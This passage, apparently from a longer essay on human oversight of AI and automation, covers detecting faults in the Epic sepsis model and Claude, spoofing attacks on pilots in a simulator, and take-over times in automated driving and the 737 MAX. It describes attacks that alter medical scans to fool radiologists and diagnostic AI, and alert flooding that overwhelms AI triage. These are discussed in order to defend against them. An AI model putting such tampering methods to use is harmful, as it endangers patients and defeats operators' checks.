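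The same timing could mislead a doctor on the ward, because an alert that arrives just after she has ordered antibiotics looks correct. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that supports this explanation. When the researchers used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher risk scores to just 53% of the patients who got sepsis. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients.

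The model was weaker at Michigan than Epic's figures had suggested, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for its AUC in outside evaluations. None of this shows that the model got worse over time, but the operator faces the same problem as after a decline, because the system is less accurate than people believe.

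Users did notice a sudden change in the same model. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

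Nurses could report this fault within weeks because every extra alert gave them extra work. Counting the cases that the model missed took a team with thousands of records and its own definition of sepsis. However, the model may not have become less accurate during the pandemic. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their data do not support the claim in Mayo Clinic Platform's article that the model was ineffective in that period.

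### Six weeks of worse answers

People who use a language model over the internet depend on servers they cannot inspect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults in the company's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed on 4 September, on all of Anthropic's own servers by 16 September |
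| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| A change that exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Wrong choice of words by Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | Reversed on 4 and 12 September |

Users noticed first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. By then the routing fault had been running for about three weeks. The first fix came 30 days after the fault began.

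At first the routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If 5% of answers are normally poor and every misrouted request gets a poor one, the fault would have raised the share of poor answers to about 5.8%, and someone would have to grade nearly 8,000 answers to establish the rise at odds of 100 to 1. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. That would raise the share of poor answers to about 20%, and someone would have to grade only 32 answers to detect it. On these assumptions, Anthropic had a good excuse for missing the fault in early August but a much weaker one at the end of the month.

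Averages also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a server of the wrong type had handled someone's request, it was likely to handle their follow-up requests too, so a few people had consistently bad service while others had no trouble. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic lists several other things that delayed its diagnosis. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

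Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another decline to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default, one contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one added an instruction to keep answers short. As before, users complained first, and the company at first couldn't reproduce the problem. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests. Many staff were using different versions of the product from the public (InfoQ, 2026).

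The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, establishing it would take about 1,700 test tasks, or fewer if the testers ran the same tasks on both versions and compared the results task by task.

One customer, Stella Laurenzo, did gather evidence on that scale. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool uses, and concluded that the model had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, though the symptoms match closely. Most users had only their impressions, and some told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Vague complaints may be the earliest sign of a fault, so a supplier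 that dismisses them can lose time as well as its customers' trust.

### Pooled records, control charts and notices

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can track many cases at once. The detection times above support this, but pooling cases works well only when a fault affects everyone. If 50 clinicians share an aid with a 5% error rate and a broken data feed raises one clinician's rate to 40%, the pooled rate rises only to 5.7%. At 50 known outcomes a day, detecting that increase would take about 186 days, compared with about eight days using only the affected clinician's records.

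Whoever monitors the pooled data should therefore also break it down by ward, type of patient and software version. Each extra breakdown adds another chance of a false alarm, so a hospital with 50 separate tallies might demand odds of 5,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Finding the broken feed would take about 15 days at those odds, which is still far better than 186.

Pooling records also does not correct for a poor measure of the outcome. Epic had plenty of records when it tested its sepsis model, but it compared the model's scores with billing codes and the times at which clinicians acted. A hospital that monitored the model against the same codes would probably have found it satisfactory.

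A control chart plots a rate over time with limits that mark its normal variation, often three standard deviations either side of the average. Wong, Cao and colleagues' figures for the 24 hospitals show how one might have worked. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, an average of 9.0% of patients set off a sepsis alert, and the week-to-week variation would put the limits at about 7.7% and 10.3%. In the week that began seven days after the first case, the share reached 10.6%, above the upper limit. Someone watching the chart would have had a warning by the end of that week, at least one week before Michigan paused its alerts. A chart of alert counts would have given no warning, because there were fewer patients and the number of alerts was normal.

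This reconstruction was made in hindsight, from combined figures that no hospital had at the time. It also illustrates the main weakness of charting a system's output. The chart shows that something has changed, but people still have to work out whether the model is failing or the patients are sicker.

Charting known errors is a more direct way to check whether the system has got worse, and the chart can use the odds calculation. To watch for a rise from 5% to 10%, the hospital adds 0.69 to a running total for every error and subtracts 0.054 for every right answer, never letting the total go below zero. It investigates when the total reaches 4.6. The total keeps falling back to zero at the normal error rate, but at 10% it reaches 4.6 after roughly 200 known outcomes. At 50 outcomes a day, the hospital should expect a false alarm every few months. Late or missing outcomes will delay detection.

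Guan and colleagues explain that when outcomes are missing, monitors can compare the inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. This can quickly reveal a broken data feed or a different mix of patients. It cannot reveal a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes, because the inputs and outputs may both stay the same. Even when outcomes are available, monitors can miss drift if they track the wrong measure. Guan and colleagues describe seven models of acute kidney injury that researchers followed for nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but the probabilities they gave no longer matched how often patients fell ill. A hospital that tracked only the ranking would have seen nothing wrong, but doctors who treated every patient above a 10% risk would have treated the wrong number of people.

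A dated list of updates helps diagnose a jump in complaints by showing what changed that day. But suppliers can announce only changes they know about and consider important. Anthropic considered the server change of 29 August 2025 routine, and it was unlikely to announce its own bugs in advance.

Telling users about a change does not ensure they act on it either. When Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning in March 2026, it explained the change in the product and later added reminders that users could reverse it. Most users kept the new default. Some may have preferred faster answers, but others complained that the tool had become less intelligent.

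People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had online participants correct a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round, participants compared the old agent with an updated one and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse. When participants watched both versions on the board they had just corrected, they chose the better version after only 42.0% of the harmful updates, compared with 72.7% when they watched a board on which the two versions differed most.

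The participants may have been especially inclined to see improvement because they had supplied the corrections themselves, and a game with coloured balls is very different from hospital work. Another group received only a notice that the agent had changed and had to continue with the new version, so the experiment does not measure what people conclude from a notice alone. Still, even a side-by-side demonstration helped little when the researchers chose the wrong example. A useful notice would include cases that the old and new versions handle differently, particularly those the new one handles worse.

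Even a better model can mislead people who are used to the old one. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it outperformed the original at all four health systems they studied, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three. In the 2021 study, Michigan's threshold for the old model had been 6. A nurse who keeps reading scores as before will misjudge patients until someone explains the new scale.

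All four systems calculated the old model's scores in the background after the switch, which let the researchers compare both versions on the same patients. A hospital can also do this before a switch, by running the new version without showing its output to staff. The supplier has to keep both versions available, and the comparison finds only faults that appear during the trial. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

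## Recognising an attack

The faults in the previous section were accidents, and staff could in principle notice them because errors became more frequent. An attacker can avoid a noticeable rise in errors. Someone who wants one patient misdiagnosed only has to alter that patient's scan. One extra error among thousands of cases will not show on a control chart, and a check of a random sample will probably miss it too.

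An attacker can also falsify the evidence that the operator would use for checking. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while replaying normal readings to the operators. Watching the screens more carefully would not have helped, because the false readings were plausible.

The opposite tactic is to set off a warning repeatedly when nothing is wrong, until the operator turns it off. The warning will then not sound in a real emergency.

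### Pilots under attack in a simulator

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested how professional pilots respond to silent and noisy attacks. They recruited 30 pilots with current or recent Airbus A320 qualifications. Each pilot flew a half-hour practice flight in a simulator, then three more flights that each included an attack on a different safety system.

One attack set off the ground proximity warning, which sounds when an aircraft approaches the ground too fast. Another simulated aircraft on a collision course, and the collision avoidance system issued instructions to climb or descend. The last falsified the glide slope, a radio signal that marks the correct path down to the runway.

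| False signal | What the pilot noticed | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity | A sudden alarm at about 500 feet | 20 abandoned the landing, 10 landed | 12 of the 20 switched the system off |
| Collision avoidance | Repeated orders to climb or descend | 29 obeyed | 26 reduced the alerts, including 11 who switched the system off |
| Glide slope | No alarm, but the aircraft was too high | 26 abandoned the landing, 4 corrected their path and landed | 25 of the 26 would not have trusted the signal again |

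Pilots reacted fastest to the ground alarm, which sounded between 450 and 500 feet. Those who abandoned the landing stopped descending at 404 feet on average, about four to eight seconds after the alarm at a descent rate of 700 feet a minute. But they were following a drill that is the same for true and false alarms, so their speed does not show how soon they recognised the alarm as false. Of the ten who landed despite the alarm, seven had identified it as false, and five felt able to ignore it because the weather was good.

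Pilots took much longer to notice the false glide slope. They abandoned the landing at 930 feet on average, with just over a minute left before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed fine at first and the problem became obvious only when they could see the runway's approach lights. These lights show whether an aircraft is too high or too low, and they don't depend on the radio signal. In thick fog the pilots would have seen them much later.

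Pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 false orders from the collision warning system before they reduced the alerts. Most of those who then switched the system off did so after about three more warnings. Smith and colleagues found that pilots took longer to identify this attack than the others, but slow recognition explained only part of the delay. Most pilots worked out that the intruders were not real, because air traffic control could not see them and pilots normally receive at most one such order a year. However, pilots have to obey an order within seconds, ignoring a real one could cause a collision, and they had no checklist for false ones. Three pilots kept obeying orders they believed to be false because they thought turning the alerts down was riskier.

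Silencing the ground alarm may have been reasonable, since most pilots who did so were sure where they were and the land around the airport was flat. In mountains or poor visibility, doing so would have removed a safeguard they needed. None of the 12 would have trusted the system again later in the flight, so an attacker could have deprived them of it without doing anything more.

The pilots knew the experiment was about cyber attacks, though not which attacks or when, so they were probably quicker to suspect one than a crew on an ordinary flight. But they flew alone on generic controls, and eight of them felt that the set-up limited them heavily. All three flights after the practice contained an attack and none a real emergency, so the experiment cannot show how often a pilot who has learned to distrust a warning would ignore a real one.

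Smith and colleagues argue that crews should handle an attack much as they would a fault, since both interfere with the aircraft. This is reasonable for the first response, but the choice of backup may depend on the cause. An accidental fault in one system usually gives crews little reason to doubt the others, whereas an attacker may have falsified the backup too. After abandoning the landing, nine pilots switched to an approach based on satellite navigation. An attacker can also falsify satellite positions, and crews flying near conflict zones have reported this in recent years. Newer ground proximity systems use satellite positions too, so the same attack could cause errors in both the backup approach and the warnings. Smith and colleagues point out that attacking several systems at once costs more and is easier to detect, which limits the danger but does not remove it.

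### Altered and invented scans

Radiologists get no alert when a scan has been tampered with. In *CT-GAN* (2019), researchers used AI to add signs of lung cancer to some scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. The researchers reported success rates of 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and asked them to find it in 20 more scans. The radiologists were still fooled by 70% of the added cancers and 90% of the removals. The warning probably helped more with added cancers because a removed cancer leaves little to examine. The comparison with the first test is rough, since there were only three radiologists and their task had changed. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers, and the researchers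 thought they might not report an attack even if they suspected one.

By 2026, researchers could produce convincing X-rays with general-purpose AI tools. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries rated the technical quality of real and ChatGPT-generated X-rays without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven recognised that some images were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they classified 75% of these images correctly, and 70% in a second set from another generator, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These figures don't show how much the warning helped, because the first result counts radiologists and the later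 ones count images.

Radiologists who know that forgeries are present can still miss most of them. In July 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* that four radiologists identified 45.0% of synthetic chest X-rays and wrongly doubted 7.6% of real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images generated from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. By the alarm arithmetic described earlier, if one X-ray in 1,000 were synthetic, radiologists with these overall rates would doubt about 170 real ones for each forgery they caught, too many for most departments to investigate.

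Training can also increase suspicion without improving judgement. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five breast radiologists to pick out mammograms in which AI had added or removed signs of cancer. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. After the radiologists had viewed 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images, and the others did not change significantly. Even before seeing any altered images, one radiologist had judged only 60% of a set of entirely real images to be real.

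A second opinion from an AI may add little if the AI reads the same altered file. The cancer screening model in the *CT-GAN* experiment found cancer in all 30 scans with added growths. In the mammogram study, the diagnostic model gave a wrong answer on 69.1% of altered images whose originals it had classified correctly. A radiologist who was also misled by the altered image might then take the AI's agreement as confirmation of a false diagnosis.

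Some attacks mislead the AI by changing an image in ways a person can't see. Zhou and colleagues think an expert may catch these easily, since the AI's answer won't match the picture. There is reason to doubt this, because the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often misread unaltered mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

In practice, radiologists have evidence that many of these experiments left out. Zhou and colleagues note that a patient's history and earlier scans can reveal that the real image has been replaced with an entirely different one. Wang and colleagues' readers saw only the patient's age, sex and a description of the disease with each X-ray. An earlier scan would help less against a small change, such as an added growth, because a patient who has developed cancer would also have a new growth.

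### Alerts that nobody reaches

Security analysts, who watch computer networks for intruders, must find real attacks among many false alerts. If they cannot investigate every alert, an attack can succeed even though the software detected it. Organisations therefore use AI to triage alerts, ranking them by urgency and closing those that look harmless.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real attack, and has time to investigate 100. If it chooses at random, it will reach the real one 10% of the time. If triage software passes on 100 alerts and includes the real one nine times in ten, the team will reach it 90% of the time. But if the attacker sets off 300 more alerts that the software rates as serious, the team will have time for only a quarter of the 400 passed on. Its chance of reaching the real one falls to 22.5%, although the software still includes it nine times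 in ten.

The software also closes the real alert one time in ten. This can do more harm than leaving the alert in the queue, because colleagues may assume that someone has already checked it. A random check of 45 of the 900 closed alerts would find it only one time in 20.

It may be better to choose which closed alerts to review by what they could lead to. If 40 of them concern the few machines that control a factory or hold patient records, an analyst could review all 40 with about as much effort as the random sample takes. This would find any wrongly closed alert about those machines, provided the analyst recognised it, but would miss an attacker who started somewhere less important. A sudden flood of alerts is itself worth investigating, just as the pilots were right to be suspicious of several collision orders in one flight.

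### Independent evidence and a way to fall back

The approach lights helped the pilots because the attacker had not falsified them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* similarly advises training staff at industrial plants to check an AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses, vibration or temperature sensors, and voltage readings. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical processes, such as dams and wastewater treatment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance in December 2025 with eight partner agencies in the US and six other countries.

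A second sensor gives independent evidence only if the attacker would have to falsify it separately. If both sensors send their readings through the same compromised computer, their agreement proves little. If two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one to believe. A third sensor can show which one is wrong, provided that the attacker does not control two of the three. The operator also has to see the disagreement, so the display should show the separate readings instead of an average.

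For scans, digital signatures can handle much of the checking. The scanner attaches a code to each image, and the viewing software uses it to check that nobody has changed the file since. This spares radiologists from having to judge by eye, which they do poorly. *CT-GAN* describes signatures as the best way to detect tampering. The standard format for medical images already allowed them in 2019, but the researchers had not seen a hospital imaging system using them. Signatures do not help if the scanner itself is compromised or the viewing software does not check the code.

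Software for detecting AI-generated medical images has had mixed results. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents a detector that outperformed human experts on several kinds of medical image in its developers' own tests. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026) found that the best commercial detector had an AUC of only 0.79 on forged laboratory images. The 24 expert reviewers in that study were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Laboratory images differ from patients' scans, but the result suggests that a hospital should test a detector on forgeries from current image generators before relying on it.

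CISA and its partners also warn that overreliance on AI can lead plant operators to make omission errors and lose their manual skills. Operators may misinterpret the AI's output or lack the expertise to troubleshoot it. The agencies recommend that staff keep up their manual skills and have clear written procedures for incidents. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

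In the guidance, the agencies ask plant owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required standard. They also ask owners to plan how to bypass or replace the AI and to include attacks on it in their incident plans. This advice is voluntary and general. The agencies do not suggest values for the thresholds or cite experiments showing that the training works. A threshold based on the AI's performance is useless if the attacker has falsified the readings used to measure that performance, so owners need to measure it with something the attacker cannot reach.

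An owner can estimate how likely an attack must be to justify falling back. If *F* is the cost of falling back and *L* is the extra loss from carrying on during an attack, falling back is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds *F*/*L*. If running a plant by hand for a day costs $20,000 and acting on false readings for a day would cost $2 million, the threshold is 1%. Operators who must prove an attack is under way before switching to manual control will therefore usually switch too late.

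The same reasoning explains why so many pilots abandoned the landing. Smith and colleagues' estimates imply that abandoning a landing costs about $216 in fuel for a Boeing 737, including the second approach, which is trivial compared with the cost of a crash. Diverting to another airport costs an airline between £10,000 and £80,000, so it needs stronger grounds. But an attacker who wants only to cause disruption succeeds each time a pilot abandons a landing, even if everyone is safe. Operators therefore need a backup they can keep using after the first false alarm, such as a different type of approach, so that they don't have to repeat the emergency response.

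Rehearsal can make the switch quicker, and 28 of the 30 pilots thought that simulator training for cyber attacks would be valuable. They may have been more positive because they were answering the researcher who had just run the experiment. Some warned that such training could teach pilots to ignore or distrust their instruments. Trainers could reduce that risk by mixing real emergencies with false warnings, so that pilots have to check each warning against other evidence.

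## Taking over in time

A backup helps only if the operator switches to it soon enough. The time budget is the time left before harm occurs. Within it, the operator has to complete the stages described earlier, from noticing and understanding the problem to choosing a response and acting. The action also needs time to work. A car, for example, keeps moving for a while after its driver brakes. These steps can take weeks in a hospital, but in a car or an aircraft they may have to fit into seconds.

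### How long drivers take

Most measurements of take-over time come from research on automated driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it signals that the participant must take over or an obstacle appears. The researchers then time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car travelling at 108 km/h covers about 82 metres.

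Average takeover times in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, participants had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when the time budget was large than when it was small, so the figures partly reflect how long people choose to take. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. People were one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. The overall average may therefore underestimate how long a driver would take in a first emergency after months of uneventful trips.

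Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car keeps going at 30 metres a second until the driver brakes. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, then stops it in 56 metres. The table compares a driver who takes the average time with one who takes 1.33 seconds longer, the average delay caused by holding a device.

| Time budget | Driver brakes after 2.72 seconds | Driver brakes after 4.05 seconds |
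|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Hits the obstacle at 61 km/h | Hits it at 108 km/h |
| 5 seconds | Stops 12 metres short | Hits it at 76 km/h |
| 6 seconds | Stops 42 metres short | Stops 2 metres short |

An average driver with four seconds to take over reacts well within that time but still crashes, because too little time is left to stop the car.

Averages also hide slow individuals, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. With a time budget of five seconds, a driver has to brake within about 3.1 seconds. Suppose that individual times had a standard deviation of one second around the average of 2.72 seconds, with the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times. About 28% of drivers would then brake too late, although the average driver would stop with 12 metres to spare.

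A short take-over time does not show that the driver did the right thing either, because a driver can quickly swerve into another car. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of this research, lists trust, fatigue and alcohol among the factors that affect how well people control the car after taking over, but not among the main influences on take-over time. A researcher who measured only the time could therefore miss the effect of alcohol.

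Nearly all of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, and only five used a real car. The analysis could not cover drowsiness or how long the car had been driving itself, because many papers did not record them. Both could matter a great deal on a long motorway journey.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

Researchers at Volvo tested whether keeping drivers attentive is enough for them to take over in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten et al., 2018) reports test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car. The test car did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

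Instructions or classroom training had explained the system's limits to the drivers, including objects in the lane, and the experimenters reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used video to find when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did each of these later, and some never touched the wheel. The 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner than the other 46.

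The object came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle and reappeared about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. Under the same braking assumption as before, a driver who waited until then at the car's top speed of 70 km/h had less than two seconds to start braking to stop in time, which is less than the average take-over time. The drivers who avoided the object had probably prepared after first glimpsing it, or steered around it.

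The drivers who crashed had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis in which 95% of these drivers said they had expected the car to deal with it. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, but the researchers asked about trust afterward, and drivers may have overstated it to explain the crash. Drivers may also have felt safer on a test track, with a safety driver in the back seat, than they would on a road. They hit the inflatable car about as often as the garbage bag, so they were probably not just ignoring a bag that looked harmless.

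Drivers on public roads have made similar mistakes while paying less attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts telling him to keep his hands on the wheel.

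The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation that included the update. These crash counts do not show whether people drive more safely with Autopilot than without it, which would require comparing similar trips on similar roads.

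In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants either drove themselves or supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. They responded to hazards significantly later when supervising, which left them less time to avoid a collision. When they drove themselves, most acted before the hazard had fully developed.

### One fault and many alarms

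Pilots receive far more training than drivers, but they too can lose time working out what is wrong. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong.

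When Boeing assessed this hazard for certification, it followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and correct it immediately. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the crews did not respond this way. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, and pilots could stop it at any time by pressing switches on the control wheel. On both flights that crashed, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.

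| Flight | After the first nose-down movement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | The crew countered several more movements, then cut power to the stabiliser motor. They restored it briefly, and the problem returned | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | The crew countered more than 20 further movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | The captain partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second, and the crew then cut the power. It seems to have been back on about half a minute before the crash | Crashed |

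On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first pressed the switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move. NTSB does not say how many seconds "immediate" meant. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX quotes an international review which doubted that the three-second reaction time in FAA guidance was appropriate. In a statement on the report, the committee (2020) said that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. The captain took at least three times as long as either figure.

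Boeing already had evidence that pilots might be slower. In simulator tests in 2012, one of its pilots reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Two pilots are too few to show how often airline crews would be that slow, but one failure was a good reason to test more. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

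Boeing's simulator tests also made diagnosis too easy. They reproduced the stabiliser's movement and the heavier controls, but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the faulty sensor made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of an approaching stall, and triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to work out which problem to tackle first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

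A prompt correction did not end the emergency, because MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilots released the switches if the faulty reading persisted. On the Lion Air flight this happened at least once every 18 seconds on average for six minutes, so the crew had little time between corrections to look for the common cause. Boeing had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a response from the pilots.

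By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had told pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The crew cut it soon after MCAS moved the stabiliser a second time, so they had apparently identified the right procedure. But cutting the power did not undo the earlier movements. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the crew had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

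NTSB compares these flights with Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Probes that measure airspeed had become blocked. French investigators concluded that the series of failure messages on the display did not help the crew diagnose the blockage quickly or find the right procedure. They recommended studying a dedicated warning that would help crews understand the situation. The aircraft was at cruising altitude, so the crew had minutes to respond, and a display that showed what was wrong would have helped them more than faster reflexes.

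### False deadlines and losses already under way

Operators can also respond in time but act on a wrong understanding of the situation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified them as incoming missiles. Because an incoming missile leaves a crew only seconds to respond, the wrong classification also misled crews about how long they had to check it.

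Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the Patriot case as an example of commission errors and trace them to the Army's training, rules and procedures. They contrast the Army's bias towards the system with the Navy's bias towards the human in its use of Aegis, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes. Neither bias is safe in every case. A rule that made crews wait for a second source before firing would protect friendly aircraft but delay the response to a real missile.

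In other failures the harm begins at once and grows, so there is no single deadline. At the US trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, a faulty software release kept sending unintended orders to the stock market. Staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which produced more unintended orders. Losses grew while they looked for the cause. In such cases it makes sense to disconnect the system before looking for the cause, provided that someone present has the authority to disconnect it.

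People often blame the operator for such failures. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the blame when a complex system fails. Investigators can test whether the blame is fair by comparing the time budget with the response times of similar trained operators facing the same alarms. If many of those operators would have been too slow, replacing the one who failed will not make the system safe.

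### Skill lost through disuse

If unused skills and knowledge fade, as Bainbridge argued, operators should also respond more slowly. Sánchez describes diagnosis as a mixture of slow analysis and fast recognition of familiar patterns. An operator who has forgotten the patterns has to rely on slow analysis, and people can hold only about four items in mind while they do it, a limit that several simultaneous alarms can easily exceed.

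Direct evidence that disuse slows people down is limited. In the driving experiments, drivers took over one second faster the second time, but this could be due to practice or to knowing by then that the car might hand over control. There is better evidence that disuse can make people less accurate.

The most prominent recent example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began to use AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards, according to Sánchez. The fall is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, and appears to be the 6% drop that Bengio and colleagues cite.

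The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have been at lower risk, for instance because doctors chose AI for cases they expected to be difficult. Doctors may also have been busier. Sánchez therefore rates the finding as a signal that needs further research and says it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Although his search ran until August 2026, his review relies on this single study for the claim. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test them all without it. Testing them again later would show whether the skill returns.

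Even if the loss is real, AI may still find more adenomas overall. It raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. If a clinic gained 8.8 points with AI, as in the second trial, and lost six points without it, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about 41% of colonoscopies. This estimate combines results from different hospitals and assumes that doctors' performance with AI does not decline too. It also does not cover a day when the software breaks down and every patient faces the lower rate.

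### Four ways to make the time sufficient

Designers can give operators more time or make them quicker. Or they can have the system protect people when the operator does not respond.

| Option | What it improves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warning | Time for every step | The system does not detect the problem |
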